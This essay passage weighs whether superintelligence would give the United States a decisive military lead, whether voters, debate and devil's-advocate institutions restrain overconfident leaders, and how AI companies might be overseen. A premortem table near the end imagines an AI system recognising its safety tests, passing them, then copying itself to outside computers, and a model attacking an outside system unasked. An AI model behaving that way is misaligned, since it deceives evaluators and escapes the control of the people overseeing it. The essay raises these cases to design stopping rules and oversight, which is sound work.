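Even twenty years might not be enough against a nuclear power. Designs also have to be turned into weapons, and Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm needs factories, supplies, trained people and thousands of small decisions. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work Modern War Institute discusses, finds that widely useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy. A superintelligence might speed this up by running the factories itself. But it couldn't deduce the location of a submarine that no sensor had detected, or which way a general would attack if he had decided by tossing a coin.

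A country with better AI would still have to turn military power into a political result. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* describes six "theories of victory", or accounts of how better AI leads to an outcome worth having. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, examines how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AI advances and finds that dominance wouldn't follow automatically. A country could grow much richer and more influential through AI and still be unable to give orders to a nuclear-armed rival.

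For now, the promise that superintelligence would be decisive resembles the earlier promises about new weapons. A system that can keep inventing might overcome countermeasures that would defeat a single invention, so this promise is somewhat more credible than the earlier ones, but not enough to justify Trump's confidence.

Some evidence could change this assessment before a war, such as a growing lead. RAND distinguishes a temporary head start from a "decisive economic advantage", in which an early lead reinforces itself and lasts. The case for a decisive lead would be stronger if AI-driven research stretched America's half-year lead over China to one year and then to two, without tighter chip controls to explain it, and weaker if the gap stayed at half a year while AI improved faster than ever.

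The price of finished military hardware would be another sign, since Pimpale's argument requires satellites and interceptors to become much cheaper to build, not just to design. Navies could also test whether AI can find submarines by hunting their own, as long as the crews knew about the hunt and had equally good AI to help them hide. If the hunters repeatedly found crews who kept changing their methods, that would be strong evidence against Fearon's argument.

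Governments would probably keep such results secret, so the public might have to rely on officials who wanted the project to continue. A navy that could find its own submarines would still not know whether China had hidden a few warheads elsewhere.

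## Whether voters and open debate restrain overconfident leaders

People who want America to win the AI race often argue that the world would be safer if a democracy won it. One reason to agree is that elected leaders answer to voters and have to defend their plans against critics. If these checks stop bad plans, the wars of kings and dictators are a poor guide to what an elected president will do, and we have less reason to doubt his claims.

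### How often democracies win the wars they start

In *Democracies at War*, Reiter and Stam (2002) studied wars between states from 1816 to the 1980s and found that democracies won nearly all the wars they started. The table shows their results, excluding draws. Mixed regimes have some limits on the ruler, but not enough to count as democracies.

| State that started the war | Won | Lost | Success rate |
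|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 14 | 1 | 93% |
| Mixed regime | 21 | 15 | 58% |
| Dictatorship | 21 | 14 | 60% |

At a success rate of 93%, these elected leaders would have overestimated their chances of winning by only 7 percentage points on average, even if all of them had been certain of victory.

Reiter and Stam think democracies choose their wars well for two reasons. Elected leaders expect voters to remove them if they start a war and lose, whereas a dictator can use the police to stay in power. Elected leaders also have better information, because newspapers and opponents can attack a bad plan and officers can deliver bad news without fear of prison. Noahpinion's *Western democracies are actually pretty good at war* quotes Reiter and Stam on what happens when leaders lack this information. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Vladimir Putin's generals reportedly hid from him how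 little their army had improved.

In the 93% figure, a war counts as won if the attacker did better than its enemy at achieving its military goals. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a victory by that standard. Reiter (2010), in *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, defends the standard on the grounds that people can argue forever about a war's long-term effects. He adds that a stricter standard would also turn many dictators' victories into defeats, including Germany's over France in 1940. His defense is fair for comparing types of government, but it doesn't show whether leaders who pick winnable wars also foresee the aftermath, which matters more for winning an AI race safely.

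Reiter and Stam's figures also give a reason to doubt that careful choice of wars explains most of the democratic advantage. When attacked, democracies won 63% of the time and dictatorships 34%. That 29-point gap is nearly as large as the 33-point gap among states that started wars, although the attacked states hadn't started the war. They still had some choice, since they could have given in. But democracies seem to have other advantages once a war begins, and Reiter and Stam argue that democracies' soldiers show more initiative.

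### The recounts

In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, Downes (2009) added draws back into the analysis, because a leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid stalemates as well as defeats. He also separated countries that joined a war late from those that fought from the start. Democracies still won somewhat more often than other states, but the differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

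The result is fragile because the table has only 15 democratic initiators. Two of their victories are Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, after which American pressure made Israel give back the land it had captured, and its 1982 invasion of Lebanon, which most analysts consider a draw. If neither counts as a victory and Vietnam is added as an American draw, the democratic record drops from 14 wins out of 15 to 12 out of 16, or 75%. The rates for other governments would fall too, since dictatorships also started wars that ended in draws, such as North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

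Reiter and Stam replied that Downes should have separated mixed regimes from dictatorships, because mixed regimes do worst. In *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), Downes answers that he tested this, and that allowing for mixed regimes to do worse than both dictatorships and democracies explained the outcomes no better than a straight-line relationship between democracy and victory. His results don't prove that democracies have no advantage, because with so few wars a modest one would be hard to tell from luck.

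Desch (2002) argues in *Democracy and Victory* that wealth and power explain why democracies tend to win wars. Rich, well-educated countries with secure borders are more likely to become democracies and also more likely to win wars, so democracy and victory could go together without one causing the other. He compares Britain and France, which both fought many wars before they were democracies. Britain has won 81% of its wars since 1648 and 89% of those since 1815, while France has won 58% and 56%. Neither record changed much as the country became more democratic, which is consistent with Britain winning because of its money and the English Channel. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had a strong parliament long before most people could vote.

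Desch also excluded wars that he considered unfair tests, such as those in which one side was far stronger. That left 21 of 75 wars, and the more democratic side won 12 of them. But a careful leader would choose to attack a much weaker country, so excluding lopsided wars removes some of the best evidence that democracies choose their wars well. Reiter and Stam were among the critics who objected to the exclusions in an exchange in International Security, which had published his article.

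Another of Desch's arguments seems mistaken. He reports that one more point of democracy improves an attacker's chances of winning far less than one more unit of military power. But the democracy score runs from −10 to 10, while a single unit of power covers the whole range from having none of the strength in a war to having all of it. By his own figures, moving from the bottom of the democracy scale to the top would raise an attacker's chances by very roughly 50 percentage points. The same calculation does support him in another way, because democracy helps countries under attack almost as much as it helps attackers.

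### Whether leaders fear the voters

Desch points out that a dictator who loses a war may face exile, prison or death, whereas an elected leader may lose office. So even if defeat is less likely to bring down a dictator, he could be just as wary of it.

Voters also punish failure less reliably than Reiter and Stam's theory requires. Downes cites Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans's finding that neither victory nor defeat had a systematic effect on whether democratic leaders lost office. President George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 and lost the next election. His son, George W. Bush, won re-election in November 2004, a month after American inspectors reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of the banned weapons he had cited to justify the war.

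Reiter and Stam instead think voters mainly punish leaders for defying public opinion when they make a decision, whatever happens later. As Downes observes, this fits badly with their main claim, because the public may support an unwinnable war or oppose a winnable one. Their view also assumes that leaders follow public opinion, when they often shape it.

Fear of voters can even push a leader into a war he expects to go badly. Downes found that when President Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965, he and his advisers expected a long and costly stalemate. Johnson thought pulling out would cause a backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of social reforms. Reiter says they were less gloomy and thought their chances were moderate, but in neither account did Johnson expect an easy victory.

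A president could end up in Johnson's position in an AI race. If he slowed American companies down and China took the lead, voters would see the loss and blame him, but nobody would know whether slowing down had prevented a catastrophe.

Some dictators also have to answer to someone. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Jessica Weeks, 2012) divides dictatorships by who can hold the leader to account. In what Weeks calls a machine, powerful civilians inside the ruling party can punish a leader for a foolish war. In a junta, those insiders are military officers, who are more inclined to use force. In the remaining type, nobody can restrain the ruler. A University of Wisconsin–Madison page about Weeks gives Saddam Hussein and Mao as examples. Weeks found that machines were no more likely than democracies to start conflicts. Insiders in machines seldom fight at the front, but *Checks and Balances*, a course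 text on her theory, notes that they may be especially sensitive to other harms of war, such as economic decline.

### How debate failed before the invasion of Iraq

Open debate should help because a majority is less likely to be wrong than one person. If each member of a group has a 60% chance of judging a war plan correctly, the majority will be right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. This result, the Condorcet jury theorem, assumes that the members' errors are independent. If they all rely on the same false report, a larger group is no more likely to be right.

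In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argues that the Bush administration won support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq with claims that the available evidence didn't justify. The administration said that nothing could deter Saddam Hussein, that he was working with al-Qaeda and that he was close to getting nuclear weapons.

Kaufmann gives several reasons why debate failed to expose these claims. The administration controlled the intelligence agencies and could choose which of their findings to publish. The public version of the main intelligence estimate left out many of the doubts in the secret one. Americans tend to trust a president on foreign policy, and after the attacks of September 2001 few politicians wanted to look weak. Newspapers and the opposition party mostly didn't press the administration hard. Congress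 authorised the war in October 2002, less than four weeks before an election.

Critics made many of the right arguments in public before the invasion. But they couldn't see the secret evidence, so the administration could always reply that it knew more than they did.

One failure doesn't prove that debate is useless, and the bad wars it prevented are hard to count. But Downes points out that Reiter and Stam offer no evidence of public debate improving a decision to go to war. Their claim about honest military advice has more support, though such advice doesn't depend only on the type of government. Some dictators get good advice from their generals, and Johnson kept his generals out of important discussions about Vietnam.

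Reiter and Stam's case holds up only in a fairly modest form. Democracies have probably done somewhat better in the wars they started, though wealth or luck might explain it. Leaders seem to be more careful when well-informed people, whether voters or party insiders, can remove them. But two democracies still started the 2026 war with Iran based on a forecast that was much too hopeful.

### What voters would need in an AI race

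Voters can restrain an overconfident leader in an AI race only if they know what the leader has decided, feel the harmful effects early enough to act, and can remove someone responsible. For open debate to restrain the leader, critics must be able to check the evidence. How far an AI project meets these conditions depends on who runs it.

| Condition | Open government programme | Secret government programme | Private company |
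|---|---|---|---|
| Voters know about the decision | In outline | No | Only what the company reveals |
| Voters feel the costs in time | They notice the spending, but perhaps not the danger | Unlikely | They notice data centres and job losses, but perhaps not the danger |
| Voters can remove someone | Yes, at the next election | Yes, but they wouldn't know they had a reason to | No, though they can elect a government that restricts the company |
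| Critics can check the evidence | Partly | Only a few people with security clearance | Only as far as the company or the law allows |

The condition about costs is a problem for all three, because casualties can turn voters against a war during the fighting, but an AI race might do its worst harm only at the end. If a president's policy carried, say, a 5% risk of catastrophe each year, there would be an 81% chance of getting through a four-year term without one. Voters who judged him by results would then see new medicines and a growing economy, and would probably reward him for taking the risk.

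Voters could still punish a president for a policy they dislike before it does any harm, which is the kind of accountability that Reiter and Stam emphasise. Americans do seem to dislike the present pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported in October that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

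Trump continued to oppose a slowdown anyway. He may have reasoned that people who worry about AI can still vote on other issues, such as the price of petrol. Many voters may also want both slower AI development and an American lead over China, and a president can satisfy them by pursuing the lead while ignoring their wish for a slowdown.

The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections is weak evidence of a revolt against AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and this time the country was also in an unfinished war that had caused a fuel crisis. Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported that investors worried the result would slow the construction of data centres. But investors were worried about what the winners might do, which may not be why people voted for them. Better evidence would be surveys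 in which voters who changed parties named AI as a reason, or larger swings in districts where the candidates disagreed about it.

If voters turn against data centres, they may slow the race without making it safer. A politician could please them by moving a data centre to another state, where the company would train the same model with the same precautions.

Trump has little to fear from the next presidential election, because the Constitution bars him from a third term. Congress can still hold hearings and refuse funding, and his party's next candidate will have to defend his record. But that election is in November 2028. In June 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI was likely within a year or two, so the most important decisions might come before the election.

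### Secrecy

The United States government already decides in private which advanced models companies may release. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the best models up to 30 days before their release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request.

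These decisions show that an elected government can check an AI company by stopping it quickly. But voters can't easily tell whether the government is using this power well. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There are good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as those that include instructions for making a weapon. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which tests a model has to pass, or who decides.

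A leader who acts in secret may still have to answer to voters. Reiter distinguishes secret planning for an open war from covert action, such as the failed American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. A leader who plans an open war in secret loses the benefit of debate, but voters will find out about the war and can punish him if it goes badly. With a covert action, he may hope they never find out. Reiter and Stam argue that this is partly why democracies' covert actions often fail.

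A secret programme to build superintelligence would begin without public debate, as a covert action does. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, and most members of Congress who voted for the money didn't know what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in the war effort, asked about one of its factories in 1943 and agreed to drop the matter when the secretary of war told him it was secret. He didn't learn the details until April 1945, after he became president.

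If such a programme succeeded, the public would presumably hear about it eventually, and the officials in charge might expect this and be careful. The expectation would restrain them less if they thought superintelligence would make them too powerful to remove.

Secrecy also creates a conflict for people like Aschenbrenner, who want tight security to protect a lead that America could use partly for safety work. When fewer people know what a project is doing, fewer can notice that it is neglecting safety. Downes similarly objects that in Reiter's account of war, secrecy raises both the chance of victory and the chance of disaster, with no way to tell which effect is larger.

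### Who can remove the head of an AI company

Voters can't dismiss an AI company's chief executive, and shareholders may not be able to either. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, an article in Fortune, describes the structure that Anthropic set out in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees aren't allowed to directly hold Anthropic's shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

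Ordinary shareholders therefore have almost no say, which may be good for safety. Many of them would want Anthropic to release products faster, and Amodei could more easily keep his promise to stop if investors couldn't replace him for stopping. But the same arrangement would protect the founders if they became overconfident. The main check on them would be the trust, which resembles the party insiders in Weeks's machines. Its trustees could choose directors willing to replace a reckless chief executive, and they own no shares that could lose value if they did. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

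The formal right to dismiss a leader may not be enough to restrain them. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of shares. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Anthropic's trustees might face the same pressure, with far more money at stake.

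Debate about AI companies is livelier than debate about most war plans. Employees resign in public, executives write long essays about the dangers, and anyone can try the models on sale. But outsiders depend on the companies for the most important evidence, such as how an unreleased model behaves, much as critics of the Iraq war depended on the administration. The outside evaluators who have begun work at Anthropic could help if they are free to publish what they find. Reiter concedes that civilian leaders who know little about military matters may rely too heavily on their generals, as Israel's did before the invasion of Lebanon. Elected politicians may rely too heavily on AI companies for the same reason, since most know even less about training an AI model than about military matters.

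### The same test for China

Chinese voters can't remove their national leaders, so any check on an overconfident decision about AI would have to come from inside the Communist Party. Weeks's research suggests that such a check can work, but it is doubtful that China still has one. The party abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023. Noahpinion, whose author admits that he is no military expert, argues that Xi has turned a system run by bureaucrats into something closer to a traditional dictatorship, citing Xi's purges of senior officers he had appointed himself.

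Fear of punishment can also keep warnings from reaching leaders. At the end of 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a new illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours. An engineer at a Chinese AI company who saw signs that a model was escaping control might hesitate to report them, especially if the government had staked its prestige on the project.

China's leaders sometimes give way when a policy is obviously doing harm. In December 2022, after protests in several cities, the government abandoned most of the strict Covid controls that Xi had defended for almost three years. People had felt the effects of those controls every day, but they would not feel the danger from an AI model inside a data centre in the same way.

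The Chinese government can stop a private company more easily than the American government can. In November 2020 regulators halted a huge share sale by the financial company Ant Group, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. If Chinese companies are racing and their government isn't, as some of the evidence suggests, this power could make the race safer. It wouldn't help if Xi Jinping decided to race and was too sure of winning.

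## Devil's advocates, premortems and calibration training

Voters can punish a leader for a bad plan, but usually only after he has committed the country to it. Some institutions try to correct plans earlier by assigning someone to attack the plan, asking the planners to imagine that it has failed, or showing them how often they are wrong when they feel sure. If these methods work, a government or company that uses them deserves more trust when it says it can win an AI race safely.

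### Assigning someone to disagree

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) traces the devil's advocate to Pope Sixtus V, who in the late sixteenth century assigned an official to collect every argument against making someone a saint. In the modern version, planners set out their plan and its assumptions. A colleague who may privately agree then attacks both, without having to offer a better plan. The planners answer the criticism or change the plan, and the group decides.

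In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, the management researcher Charles Schwenk found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique along with an expert's advice generally made better decisions than people who received only the advice. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reports that groups of middle managers with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, but their members accepted the decisions less readily. A leader who needs everyone to work hard on a plan may therefore prefer consensus, even if the plan is worse.

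The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace someone who really disagrees. She describes one of her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Each participant believed she was exchanging arguments with three other people about how much compensation to award in a case, but the experimenters had written the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the award should be low. The third made exactly the same arguments for a high award in every session, apparently sincerely in some and at the experimenter's request in others.

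When the participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to measure the number and quality of the solutions people produced. A sincere dissenter improved the results more than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whom the group knew to believe the assigned arguments. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

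Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. Assigned and sincere dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds, a task in which people often keep funding a failing choice. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency in groups whose members had started with different preferences. If this holds for AI companies, appointing a devil's advocate will help least at a company whose doubters have already left.

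### Making sure every option has a supporter

The political scientist Alexander George wanted presidents to use the real disagreements among their officials. Under the system that George (1972) proposed in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, a president does three things before choosing a policy:

1. He makes sure that every serious option has someone to argue for it.
2. He gives extra help to advocates who lack staff, information or influence, so that the largest department doesn't win just by being the largest.
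3. He looks for faults in the process and corrects them before they affect his choice.

George identified nine such faults by studying American decisions about whether to intervene in conflicts or escalate them. One is that only a plan's supporters have examined its assumptions. This could easily happen at an AI company, where the people who best understand a new model are usually those building it.

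George wanted the president's national security adviser to manage the debate. To stay neutral, the adviser would not recommend policies, defend them in public, carry them out or protect the president's personal power. Few national security advisers have accepted such a narrow job. At an AI company, the chief executive often manages the debate while also raising money and speaking for the company, which is the mixture of roles George warned against.

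*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review by George and Eric Stern, concluded that practices like these had helped uncover avoidable errors. George was judging his own idea, and he and Stern conceded that governments had applied it too unevenly for it to be easily evaluated.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to make criticism easier for people who support a plan. Sookocheff's *The Premortem* describes a meeting of people who know the plan well, held when the organisation has almost decided on it but hasn't committed itself. The leader asks them to imagine that a year has passed and that the plan they carried out was a disaster. Everyone spends five to ten minutes writing a short history of the disaster. In Klein's version, they then take turns reading out their reasons for the failure, and the planners use the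 list to strengthen the plan. A junior official who might otherwise look disloyal for criticising the plan can impress her boss by thinking of a clever way it could fail.

Supporters of the premortem often say that it makes people 30% better at identifying why things will go wrong. The figure comes from an article by Klein, which Collins quotes in *The premortem*. Klein attributed it to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events. They presented some events as past and others as future, and some as certain and others as possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference.

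Mitchell and her colleagues didn't check whether the reasons were correct, so their paper can't show that anyone became 30% better at finding the right ones. A team could list twenty ways for a war to go wrong and still miss the most important one. The paper does support Klein's advice to tell people that the plan has failed instead of asking whether it might.

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak using one of five procedures, including the premortem. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

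Nobody carried out the flu plan, so we can't tell whether the students' lower confidence was more accurate. The recovery in their confidence is also a warning, because a team could fix every failure it had imagined and become confident again while the failures it hadn't imagined remained as likely as before.

### Two minutes of calibration training

Calibration training tries to correct the planners instead of the plan. Usually people estimate the chances that many statements are true, learn how often they were right at each level of confidence, and try again with new statements. Friedman, who found that officials at defence colleges were badly overconfident, could survey each official only once, so he tried a shortcut. Before the survey, he showed a randomly chosen group a graph of how overconfident earlier officials had been and told them that almost everyone would have scored better by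 being less certain. This took them two minutes on average. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports the results.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Officials | 689 | 643 |
| Average distance of answers from 50% | 23 points | 28 points |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.274 | 0.291 |

The improvement of 0.017 is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the unwarned officials' scores. The warning closed about two-fifths of the gap between their score and 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time, which is a lot for two minutes' reading.

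About 91% of the improvement came from the officials expressing less certainty, not from getting better at telling true statements from false ones. This helps overconfident people, but it would have worsened the forecasts of the Canadian intelligence analysts, who were already too cautious. An organisation should therefore measure its forecasters' calibration before trying to correct it. Friedman tested the officials straight after the warning, so the effect could also fade. Longer training may have more lasting effects. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, people who took a one-hour online course made better forecasts than those who didn't.

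Friedman needed only about twenty minutes to process each class's answers and give everyone feedback. Yet every class told him such feedback was new to them. American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting this kind of data, partly because they feared it would expose analysts to excessive criticism.

AI companies could collect plenty of evidence about their own calibration. Before training a model, their staff could state the chance that it will pass a certain test, or that outsiders will break its safeguards within a month. A published record of these forecasts and their outcomes would show how well calibrated the company is on such questions, but it would be much weaker evidence of how well the company can judge its chances of controlling a superintelligence.

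### Israel's devil's advocates

Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate unit since soon after the 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria attacked although Israel's analysts had been confident that they wouldn't. Kuperwasser, who had run the research division for five years, described the unit's work in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers wrote papers arguing against the analysts' conclusions and sent them straight to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision makers. They also wrote about disasters that the rest of the defence establishment considered unlikely. Ordinary analysts could write "different opinion" memos, but seldom did. Kuperwasser suggested this was because official assessments already included their views.

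On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251. The head of the Israeli military's devil's advocate unit had warned four times in the previous three weeks that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to military and political leaders on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual intelligence meeting on the 26th, and made the same argument the next day before the head of military intelligence. He thought Hamas wanted to act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering.

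The officer gave this account in a letter he wrote after the attack, when he had good reason to emphasise his foresight. But he had sent his notes to many people who could have contradicted him. The unit had done what its founders wanted, but its work made no difference.

One explanation is that the warnings were too general. Michel Wyss's assessment of the failure (CTC Sentinel, 2024) cites the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl's paradox that broad warnings are easy to get before a major attack but too vague to act on, while precise, useful ones are rare. Israel was also watching Hezbollah, which had a much stronger force in Lebanon, and couldn't keep every border on full alert.

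But Israel also had precise warnings of how Hamas might attack, in addition to the devil's advocate's explanation of why. Lawfare describes a report by Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, on an exercise in which Hamas fighters practised capturing an army post. The report warned that they planned to take 200 to 250 hostages. Junior intelligence officials say they flagged it to senior officers, who ignored them. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* argues that Israeli agencies passed around isolated reports like this one without combining them into a full assessment.

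### Why leaders hear dissent and ignore it

Israel's leaders firmly believed that Hamas was deterred, and people with a firm belief can usually fit new evidence into it. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israeli officials had dismissed contrary information or reinterpreted it to match the accepted view. Rank made it easier to dismiss warnings from below. According to The Cipher Brief, a superior threatened a border sentry with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense" about an attack.

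Another problem is that everybody expects a devil's advocate to object. If he criticises every plan, his criticism can't help a leader tell good plans from bad ones. A colleague who supports nine plans and opposes the tenth gives the leader a much better reason to worry. The Israeli unit also had a history of false alarms. According to Kohelet Policy Forum, some of the unit's first papers argued that Egypt was misleading Israel while preparing the political conditions for an attack. Egypt instead signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979.

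Constant criticism also strains relations with colleagues. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* reviews a book on the unit by three Israeli intelligence specialists, who found the unit most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the officer who ran it. So the unit depends on the goodwill of one of the people it is supposed to challenge.

Leaders may also ask only whether they believe a warning, when they should ask whether it is likely enough to justify acting. Suppose a surprise attack would do 100 times as much harm as going on alert. If the alert would prevent the attack, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%. But a leader who doesn't believe a warning may ignore it even if he thinks it has a 5% chance of being right. Acting on every such warning may be impossible, because a dozen warnings about different enemies may each have a 5% chance, and an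 army can't respond to all of them.

American intelligence officials touched on this problem when they considered appointing a devil's advocate after the same 1973 war. One official asked what they should do with the advocate's opinion: "simply ask the policymakers to worry about it?" Their 1974 study found that managers were most willing to accept the versions of the role least likely to have any effect. Marchio found no record that the director of central intelligence ever made a decision on the proposal. Two days after the September 11 attacks, a later director ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to think unconventionally. It was in place when the intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

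The Iraq Inquiry, led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the British government had presented the threat from Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. It also found that officials had identified several of the main dangers before the invasion, including internal conflict and Iranian interference. As in Israel, leaders didn't act on the available information.

The Ministry of Defence responded with a handbook called *The Good Operation*. It gives staff questions to ask about a proposed operation, such as what success would look like, and encourages "reasonable challenge" from people of any rank. This may help junior officers speak up, but it doesn't give them the power to stop an operation. Britain hasn't launched a comparable invasion since, so it is hard to tell whether the handbook would change a decision a prime minister badly wanted to make.

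### Evaluators and resignations at AI companies

Anthropic's outside evaluators are supposed to find out what is true, unlike a devil's advocate, who argues for one side. Amodei explained that they are to check on Anthropic's safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Their inside access lets them see evidence that outside critics can't, which makes it harder for the company's leaders to dismiss a warning as uninformed.

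Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have inside access, but banks don't always fix the problems they find. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors hadn't done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Those supervisors had legal powers that Anthropic's evaluators lack. Anthropic invited its evaluators, though Amodei wants governments to require other leading companies to do the same.

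Two resignations in 2026 suggest that some people inside AI companies had given up on being heard. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

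Robinson's departure is especially worrying because he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he knew how the company reached its public conclusions. Still, two people can't represent thousands of employees, and someone may leave over a disagreement in which the company was right.

Leaving can be an effective form of dissent. Public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon resigned, and Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, although he gave other reasons. But if Nemeth is right, a company that loses a sincere critic can't fully replace her by telling someone else to disagree. Its later decisions may look more unanimous and be less reliable.

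### A premortem on winning safely

Suppose the American government adopts a plan at the start of 2027 to tighten chip controls, build a lead of one to two years over China, devote part of that lead to safety, and then use superintelligence to dominate its rivals. Now imagine it is 2030 and the plan has ended in disaster. The table gives one possible failure for each part of the safe-win claim, with an early sign of trouble and a rule for when to stop. The thresholds are illustrative.

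| Part of the claim | What went wrong | Early sign | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being first | Chinese companies got around the chip controls and reached superintelligence two months earlier | A year after the controls tighten, Chinese models are still less than eight months behind | Stop relying on a lead, and seek a joint limit with China before training the next generation of models |
| Decisive lead | China hid enough warheads to refuse American demands, and the dispute became a nuclear war | In exercises, AI-assisted hunters keep failing to find American submarines | Abandon any plan that depends on disarming China |
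| Keeping control | The system recognised its safety tests and passed them, then copied itself to outside computers | A company's model attacks an outside system that nobody asked it to attack | Halt the training of more capable models until outside evaluators know the cause and have confirmed that the repair works |
| Acceptable harm | The few officials who gave the system its orders used it to stay in power | Congress loses access to the record of those orders | Suspend the government's use of the system until Congress has access again |

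The rule about control would already have halted training at OpenAI in 2026, and probably at Anthropic too. A company could reasonably object that the rule is too strict for an incident that did little damage. But it should say in advance what kind of incident would be serious enough to halt training. If it waits until an incident has happened, its leaders will be under great pressure to decide that the incident isn't serious enough.

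The rule about being first would be the hardest for a government to follow. It would require the president to stop relying on a lead just when China seemed closest to winning, and his advisers would probably tell him that one more round of chip controls would solve the problem. Talks could also fail, so the government would need to decide beforehand what it would do if China refused a joint limit. The premortem can show that the plan lacks this decision, but officials would still have to make it.

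Stopping rules can also discourage people from looking for problems. If a company must halt training whenever it finds an unauthorised attack, its managers have a reason not to search hard for one. Outside evaluators should therefore do much of the searching, and the company shouldn't be able to fire them for what they find.

It would also help if evaluators could delay a training run for a short, fixed time without having to persuade the chief executive. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit could reach every important decision-maker, but he couldn't order even a week's alert on the Gaza border. If evaluators could impose two delays a year, of two weeks each, false alarms could delay an American company by at most four weeks a year. Four weeks is a substantial part of a six-month lead over China and longer than a two-week lead over another American company, so companies would be more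 likely to accept such a power if it applied to all of them.

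## How much to discount a confident claim, with numbers

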